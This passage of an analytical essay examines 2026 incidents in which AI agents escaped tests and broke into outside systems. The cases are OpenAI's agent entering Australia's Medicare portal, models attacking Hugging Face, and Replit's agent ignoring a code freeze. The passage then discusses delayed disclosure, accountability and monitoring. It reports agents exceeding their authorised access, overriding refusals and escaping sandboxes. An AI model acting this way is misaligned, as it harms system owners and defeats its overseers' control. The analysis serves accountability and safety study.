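The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the law firm Sibenco's summary of OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, a combination of OpenAI's models got out onto the internet through a previously unknown weakness, then entered Hugging Face's systems while pursuing a goal in a cybersecurity test. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, said the danger had developed through a sequence of actions, which no single output or test score could capture. Evaluators therefore need to examine everything an agent does in pursuit of its goal.

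Anthropic reported a more ordinary mistake on 30 July. Its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests in which they were supposed to attack practice targets, after somebody unintentionally left them with internet access. Some of the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic took months to discover and disclose what had happened in them.

Outside testers have also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) describes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, on such behaviour during its own routine tests. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life, in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, says that a Google model entered three companies' systems during a test in May. This news report is weak evidence for such a serious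 claim, though the incident would resemble the others.

Once a model can reach other people's computers, its developer has in effect deployed it among strangers, even if the developer calls this testing, as all these organisations would. Uber was also testing the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent was an experimental model for internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

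The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then broke into a Medicare website that publishes statistics, where it read public and non-public files and wrote to the server. The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

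The delay was the more serious failure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian time. It was 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
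| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

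OpenAI missed the breach when it happened and found it later, while searching old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. The government had missed it too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

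The portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, with a weakness that OpenAI knew about and the government had not yet fixed. Anyone else could have found it. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and Services Australia for the other five. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message a day and a half later. They rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable if they considered only the data, but the rating may also explain why nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

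Officials were not eager for publicity either. Services Australia's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

The public account also changed. In September, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister had called the agent's dealings with three other government sites "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

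### Would a check on the outcome have helped?

Huang draws on a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate a task to an agent only if software can check the outcome automatically. The agent would also carry a specification of what it is authorised to do, derived from the task. On Huang's reading, someone who cannot formally specify the outcome has granted a licence rather than delegated a task.

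This would forbid much useful work, because people often hire help when they cannot specify the result. It also might not have protected the portal. OpenAI's agent had a fairly precise task, to find a figure for spending per person. A program that compared the agent's answer with the correct one could have approved it without detecting that the agent had broken into a government server to look for the figure.

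A useful specification has to cover what the agent must leave alone as well as what it should produce. An agent that researches published statistics can have permission only to read public pages, and other software can block anything else it tries and alert someone. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, recommended live monitoring, alerts, logs and a means of halting agents. By then OpenAI's agent had been inside the Medicare portal, although the agency did not find out until 15 September.

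### Who should answer for an agent

Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and headlines called it rogue. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think language like this draws attention away from people. When an agent deletes a database, they argue, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They add that no single person controls every step, and that the law does not yet fit systems like these. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, and the speed at which agents act makes it worse.

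In the Medicare case, though, control lay largely with one organisation. OpenAI trained the model, set the task, chose the permissions and ran the exercise, and no outside customer shared responsibility.

Matthias could still argue that nobody there could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would end with a break-in. That is probably true, but it could excuse only the breach itself. People who knew what had happened decided to let 29 days pass before the email. Kwon said they had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also told the hearing that staff had seen it as a technical matter and so had contacted technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Neither explanation involves the unpredictability of a learning machine.

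The view that designers and deployers are responsible fits the breach better. OpenAI only had to foresee that an experimental model with internet access and reduced safeguards might sooner or later enter a system it had no right to enter, not that it would enter this particular portal. The risk may look more obvious in hindsight than it did in June, before the Hugging Face attack, but a company that puts safeguards on its public products presumably has some idea of what they prevent. OpenAI also imposed the risk on people who had not agreed to it and had little to gain from it, which counts against the company on Porter's test of fairness.

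Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the system responded to the relevant reasons. The portal's refusals would have given most human researchers a reason to stop, or at least to ask someone, but neither the agent nor anything around it stopped the work. The tracing condition is harder to apply. OpenAI's later review covered billions of training and test runs, so probably nobody had this one in mind. The managers who approved running more agents than anyone could watch fit the condition best, provided they understood what the models could do.

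The safety engineers' demand for proof before use is hard to meet here, as it is with driverless cars, because the developer was running the agent partly to learn how it behaved. A risky test therefore needs an assurance case of its own. Before connecting an agent to the internet, the company would have to show that the agent's restrictions hold and that an alarm would reach somebody in time to act. It can gather some of this evidence on copies of websites, where a break-in hurts nobody. A copy is never quite like the internet, so the company would then have to extend the agent's access in small steps.

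Responsibility is harder to assign when different organisations do these jobs. Suppose a developer hires a contractor to test a model on a sealed network, but the contractor forgets to disconnect the network from the internet and the model breaks into a stranger's server. The developer knew what the model could do but believed the network was sealed. The contractor knew how the network was set up but not how effectively the model could attack real targets. Neither understood both the model and the network, so the tracing condition fails.

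It would be hard to call this a responsibility gap, because either organisation could have tested the connection beforehand. The contractor made the mistake, so it deserves blame if it was careless. The developer chose the contractor and knew how dangerous the model was, so it should have asked for proof that the network was sealed. A safety engineer would question whoever authorised the test without that proof. Cooper and colleagues' strict liability would at least let the stranger recover her losses, whichever organisation was careless.

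The Hugging Face attack is a better candidate for a real gap, at least in part. If the models escaped through a weakness that nobody knew about, the engineers who built the enclosure might not have been negligent. But engineers know that software contains undiscovered weaknesses, so they have reason to watch the agents as well as enclose them. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim disclosed it.

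The user has the strongest claim to be excused in a case like Replit's. The manufacturer warned BlueCruise drivers, whereas Lemkin himself warned the Replit agent, in capital letters. He bears some responsibility for letting an unproven tool work on live data, especially to the people whose records he held. But he could not enforce the freeze, and Replit could have built a way to do so. As far as his posts show, no one had told him that the agent could ignore it. If another company trained the underlying model, that company should have disclosed how often the model disregards instructions, but Replit still decided what it could delete.

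Australia's government may hold the developer responsible. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an official review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and fail to take reasonable steps to stop it. As described, the offence would not cover a bank that bought a sound agent and gave it reckless permissions. Courts would also have to decide what steps are reasonable before the industry has agreed on a standard of care.

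### What the companies changed

OpenAI told the October hearing that it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. It also promised to notify those affected at once, even before it has all the facts. As evidence, Kwon said that the week before, the company had notified the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but an agent had again got into someone else's system.

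By then, the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It said it was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

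Both companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. In late September, after another agent got past its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model over safety concerns, days after the Australian breach became public.

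The companies give something up when they pause, so these pauses are more than public relations. But a company that halts testing to prevent accidents also stops collecting evidence about its models, and it cannot learn from a pause alone whether its new restrictions work.

### Whether outsiders could check

Outsiders could check parts of this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own reports on the Hugging Face attack in August. Services Australia searched its logs for agent activity that OpenAI had not reported. But the agency knew to look only because OpenAI had told it, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell from its testimony how thorough its search was. A company that searches harder may also look worse, as with carmakers' crash reports.

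Everyone can see when a release doesn't happen, but a pause in training is much harder to verify because an outsider would need to see what the company's computers were doing. The companies' announcements did not include that information.

Australian police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

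Australia plans to create a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* presents mandatory reporting as settled, but the published recommendation is only that the government consider it, with no starting date. Legislation is due in Parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell the victims.
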